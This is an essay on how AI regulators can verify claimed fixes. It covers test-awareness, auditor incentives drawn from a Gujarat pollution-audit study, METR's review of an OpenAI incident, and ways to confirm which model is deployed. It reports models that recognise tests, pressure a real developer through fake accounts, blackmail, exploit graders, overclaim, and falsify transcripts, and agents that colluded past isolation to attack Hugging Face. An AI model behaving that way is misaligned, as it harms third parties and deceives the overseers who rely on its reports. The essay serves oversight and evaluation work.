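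The tester can then run the same conversations with a statement that they are part of a safety test. If the failure rate drops sharply, the model behaves better when it is told it is being tested, and its other test results deserve less trust. If the rate stays the same, that is encouraging but doesn't prove the model behaves the same way outside tests, because it may have recognized the unlabeled conversations as tests too.

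### Bad behavior in a test still counts

If a model can recognize tests, its developer can dispute any retest it fails by arguing that the model recognized the scenario as fictional, with nobody at risk, and was only role-playing.

UK AISI had a chance to examine that argument after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, working on a cybersecurity task, used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had no part in the test, to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said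 an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An AI regulator should adopt the same rule, because a model that can reason its way into treating real people as simulated could still harm them.

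Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations, so a regulator that relied on the test rate alone could also make the opposite mistake and reject a fix that works well for users.

### Comparing the retest with real use

Field records can show whether a test result holds outside the test, as road measurements did for Volkswagen. They are useful even when the product cannot recognize a test. Waymo's cars could behave differently on the street than in the exercise with buses in an Austin parking lot without detecting that it was an exercise, because a parking lot leaves out most of what happens on a street. Cameras on the district's buses recorded the later violations.

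Suppose the medical chatbot's new version fails 2 times per 1,000 in the retest, and clinicians then find 12 dangerous answers per 1,000 in a random sample of real conversations. That is over the limit, so the case reopens. The right response depends on the cause of the gap. The test questions may have left out a kind of conversation that real users often have, the graders may have applied different standards, or the chatbot may behave differently in the test.

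The tester can separate these by having the same clinicians grade both sets and then replaying the failed conversations, several times each, in the test environment and through the public product. If the chatbot fails about equally often in both, the original test set was missing something. If it fails often in the public product but rarely in the test environment, something about the environment is changing its behavior. The chatbot might be recognizing the test, or a filter might be running in only one of the two places. Replaying in both places is important because the tester picked conversations that had failed, and a model's output is partly random, so some will succeed on a second try wherever the tester runs them.

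OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between tests and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen. A regulator could make this measurement a standard part of the data developers share after a provisional closure. The regulator would need to see how the developer drew and graded the sample.

Reading the model's reasoning in those records will help less than it once did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

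### Repairs that carried over

Many repairs also work in situations the test doesn't cover. Training Claude to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself, with tools and no person to advise. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large, well-constructed set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement also survived further training, which matters to regulators because developers keep training their models after attesting to a fix.

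The successful repairs all either taught the model reasons or covered varied situations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match Anthropic's principles more closely, misbehavior on the test was 19%, compared with about 1% when they kept it. An official who reads that a developer "retrained the model on ethical advice" would not know which result to expect, so a description of the method cannot replace a measurement.

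A regulator should also test models on questions that could not have been in their training data, as Kutasov and colleagues did. They used models whose initial training was complete before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training text of later models, so a regulator that publishes its questions should expect to replace them.

These results come from Anthropic's own tests, mostly on its smaller and older models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail test does not guarantee how it will behave in situations the tests do not cover. They also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged it to.

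*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. But when peralice gave it a different task, it exploited known weaknesses in the grading, and peralice had the impression that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. The improvement was largest on tasks that were recognizable as traps.

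Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the kind of situation that led to the July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. A developer could settle much of this by showing that the improvement also appears in real use and in tests the model gives no sign of recognizing. Until it does, an official can reasonably accept the fix in the settings where it has been measured and keep any restrictions on the others.

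## Who should retest, and whether the tested model is the one in use

A retest needs a tester who has no stake in the result, knows how to test AI models, and has access to both the old and new versions. Few testers meet all three conditions.

| Tester | Independence from the developer | Skill with AI | Access | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own laboratory | High | Often limited at first | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | High to set up, lower for each test |
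| A government AI institute | High, unless it needs developers' goodwill | High | Often deep, but usually by agreement | Moderate, if the institute already exists |
| An auditor the developer pays | Low | Varies | Deep, on the developer's terms | Very low |
| Independent researchers | High | Often high | Usually only the public product | Very low |
| Affected parties with their own records | High, but they may want a particular answer | Usually low | Real use, but not the model itself | Very low |

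An agency can combine reports from affected parties with laboratory tests. Affected parties may be the first to notice that a flaw remains, as Austin's school district did using its bus cameras. A laboratory can then compare products with and without the fix, as NHTSA did with Tesla's cars.

Having the developer pay the auditor is tempting because the regulator then needs little money or staff. It is also the usual arrangement in other industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which the audited company did not hire its own auditor, and they tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

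### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

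But the factories chose and paid their auditors. They paid about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 factories under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

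- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter got $700.

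Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the factories as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard.

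The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

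The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Gujarat's regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it threatened or imposed those penalties in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories apparently cleaned up where an honest report would bring the heaviest penalties. An AI regulator should likewise expect honest retests to improve fixes only if it penalizes developers that fail them.

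Every factory in the new system was subject to all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. For example, if nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take the higher fee and still skip the work. They estimated that the system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive.

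### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay testers a fixed fee, and choose the tester for each fix at random. A second tester could repeat one retest in five, using new questions on a stored copy of the same model version. The first tester should not know which retests the second will repeat.

The two testers' results will rarely match exactly. If each runs 1,000 conversations and they find 3 and 6 failures, chance could easily explain the difference. If they find 3 and 20, it almost certainly could not, and the regulator should examine how each tester worked. The bonus should reward accuracy, since testers paid per failure would have a reason to exaggerate.

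The suspicious readings in Gujarat also suggest a check that takes almost no effort. If the limit is 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 and an auditor's clients keep passing with 4.8 or 4.9, the regulator should choose that auditor's work for repeat tests.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator began assigning auditors at random for a set fee in January 2015, but four years later it still had not introduced the repeat measurements at factories. That omission is serious because a factory could easily pay its auditor on the side. India has since extended random assignment to the whole country. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also barred auditors from having a financial interest in the projects they audit and ruled that a government official's report prevails if it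 conflicts with an auditor's. It left audit fees to later guidelines.

Random assignment requires enough qualified testers. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. Two other Indian states studied the system but did not adopt it, and 3ie gives their lack of auditors as one reason. AI regulators have a similar problem with flaws that few organizations know how to investigate. If only three can do the work and one of them advises the developer, choosing at random achieves very little.

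The shortage is less severe for many ordinary flaws. Clinicians and a statistician could retest the medical chatbot through the public product without knowing how to train a model, so a regulator could start randomly assigning testers there. For harder cases, it could build teams from several organizations or assign a tester to a developer for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business. The regulator should still rotate testers before they become too close to the company.

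### What METR could and could not establish at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited in two outside groups, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. They got far more access than outsiders usually do. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, read through more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in depth.

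The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Some had also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious examples.

METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it a complete set of records. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limitations of that set, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 more transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the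 relevant activity on the main message board. An official could check a chatbot company's logs the same way, by randomly sampling user complaints and looking for the matching conversations.

The investigators could not run experiments on the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators also lacked the time to read the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. The model made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. A regulator in the same position should at least have another company's model repeat part of the analysis.

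METR investigated the incident but did not examine any fix. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the company's safeguards worked and what OpenAI planned to change. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company investigated how to prevent a recurrence and engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. An official who read that METR had investigated the incident could easily assume it had also verified the fix.

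OpenAI also had considerable influence over the investigation. It set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the investigation covered only July 7 to 13. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access proved insufficient.

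The criticism describes the terms fairly, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also won the right to describe the terms of its access and to indicate whether OpenAI had removed anything important. But METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A tester with a legal right of access, like the one the European Commission has for general-purpose models, would not have to worry about being invited back.

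### Protecting outsiders and supervising auditors

People outside the company find many flaws by looking for them. But a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so a researcher who tries could lose access to the product or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers send developers standardized flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run open reporting programs and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to other companies whose products might have the same flaw.

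The protection needs limits, because an attacker caught stealing user data could otherwise claim to be doing research. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend protecting only good-faith work that follows established practices. A developer's promise also cannot protect a researcher from prosecution for offenses such as producing illegal images, so the regulator may have to arrange that kind of test itself.

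After a developer attests that a flaw has been fixed, a regulator can invite the researcher who reported it to retest the model. The researcher knows how they triggered the flaw and will often want to know whether it is gone.

Brundage and colleagues also want private auditors to examine the leading developers regularly, with secure access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. Even skilled testers rely on developers' statements. METR, for instance, reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made it more confident that the results of its GPT-5 evaluation were not misleading.

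To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties to developers and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. Several of the people behind these proposals work for organizations that test or audit AI, which gives them relevant experience but also means they may benefit if governments adopt the proposals.

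Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on accreditation alone. Its auditors already had to meet technical standards, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports, yet under the old system more than a quarter of their readings falsely showed compliance. How auditors are paid may matter more than whether they are accredited, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

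### How the public can end up with a different model

Suppose an honest, skilled tester finds that version 4.2 of the medical chatbot meets its limit. Some users may still be talking to version 4.1, because companies often release updates gradually. Others may get a compressed copy of version 4.2, with its weights rounded to make it cheaper to run. The company could also send questions to a smaller model when demand is high. In each case, the test result may not apply to the answers users get, even if the company doesn't intend to deceive the regulator.

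The simplest precaution is to run some of the retest through the public product, using ordinary accounts that the developer cannot link to the regulator. This tests the model the public is using that day. But thousands of medical conversations from a few accounts may attract attention, and the developer may change the model the following week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

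Four technical methods can help connect the tested model to the one in use:

| Method | What a valid result shows | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version record with a cryptographic fingerprint | The tested files are identical to the ones on record | Almost nothing | Routine for ordinary software |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Whether the two models' answers differ noticeably | Low, usually thousands of short questions | Usable now, if the tester can query the tested version |
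| Report signed by secure hardware | A particular machine loaded the recorded files | Suitable chips, engineering work and some lost speed | In commercial use, but not standard for chatbots |
| Mathematical proof | A particular answer came from the recorded model | Far more computing than the answer itself | Mostly research on smaller models |

### Fingerprints and comparisons of outputs

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. The developer saves everything that affects the chatbot's answers, including the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and the settings. It calculates a fingerprint for each file and sends the list to the regulator with its attestation. The tester then calculates the fingerprints of the files in the test environment and compares them with the list. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely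 different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint under a modern hashing method.

Matching fingerprints show that the tester has the files the developer described, but not that the company's public servers use those files. A developer could register version 4.2, submit it for testing and continue to serve version 4.1. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes their fingerprint as much as retraining the model changes the fingerprint of its weights. Separate fingerprints for each file at least show which part changed.

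In a statistical comparison, the tester asks the tested version and the public product the same short questions many times and compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the tested version, asked to "Pick a number from 1 to 10," picks 7 in 300 of 500 tries, and the public product picks it in 225 of 500. If the two were the same model, chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million comparisons. The tester would learn almost nothing from only 20 tries each, with 7 picked 12 times and 9 times. Doctors don't need to grade the answers, so the test is cheap even with thousands of questions.

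Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. They could make the comparison because anyone can download those weights. For a private model, the developer has to keep the tested version available, and the tester must match the instructions and settings, or harmless differences in these will look like a different model.

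Finding no difference between the approved version and the one in use is weaker evidence than finding a difference. A company might have changed only how the chatbot answers questions about children's medicines, which a comparison of random numbers would probably miss. The company could also recognize the tester's account and send the tester's questions to the approved version. The tester should therefore include questions related to the flaw and use ordinary accounts.

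### Signed hardware reports and mathematical proofs

Some processors can report what software they are running. Engineers call this "remote attestation", which is different from a developer's attestation to a fix. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip records the fingerprint of the software it loads. That software then records the fingerprint of the model's weights.
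3. The tester sends the server a new random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, the random number and a key for an encrypted connection to that server.
5. The tester checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of the tested version and sends questions over that connection.

The report then shows which files that server loaded, provided the tester trusts the chip and has checked that the software uses those files to answer. It doesn't cover the company's other servers, or a filter that changes the answer after it leaves this one. Apps could check more of the service by collecting reports from randomly chosen conversations, without recording what users wrote. If 5% of conversations were going to the wrong version, 59 reports would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that version.

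Nvidia already sells AI chips that support signed reports, and Apple devices use a similar system to check a server's software before sending that server private AI requests. But Abraham and Bucknall found in 2026 that none of the nine companies they examined let outsiders confirm that the model in use was the one covered by the company's published safety evaluation.

The signatures are also less secure against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys used to sign such reports. Secure hardware usually protects a customer's data from intruders, but here the regulator would rely on it to check the company that may own the servers. The regulator would therefore also need data center inspections or a trusted operator.

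A mathematical proof avoids relying on the chip. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. When the model answers a question, software turns its calculations into equations and produces a short proof that the answer follows from the committed weights. The tester can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

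The proof covers only the answer it accompanies. The tester must also confirm that the code belongs to the tested version, and the proof must include the instructions and the random choices the model made, or the developer could change those. Producing a proof is also slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes, and the leading models are generally much larger. A regulator could use such proofs for occasional checks on small models but could not yet expect one with every answer from a popular chatbot.

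### The right model can still have the flaw

All four methods could confirm which chatbot is in use even if it still gives dangerous advice. In the medical example, version 4.2 failed in 2.8% of conversations about children's drug doses. A signed report or a mathematical proof would confirm that a parent was using version 4.2, but the parent could still get dangerous dosing advice from it. Volkswagen's cars would also have passed an identity check, because the same test-recognizing software ran in the laboratory and on the road.

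If the identity check fails, the regulator should stop relying on the old test result and rerun the acceptance test on the version now in use. A failed check does not prove that the flaw has returned, because the company may have replaced version 4.2 with version 4.3, which could be safer.

Regulators should demand more evidence that the tested model is the one in use when the possible harm is greater or the company would gain more by switching models. If a bank's chatbot misstated the bank's fees, fingerprints and a few questions from ordinary accounts would probably be enough. For the medical chatbot, the regulator could have an independent team run the full retest on a stored copy of version 4.2, then compare that copy with the public product at unannounced times while the case is provisionally closed. If the company wants the chatbot to resume answering questions about children's doses,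 the regulator could also require signed hardware reports from the servers that handle them.
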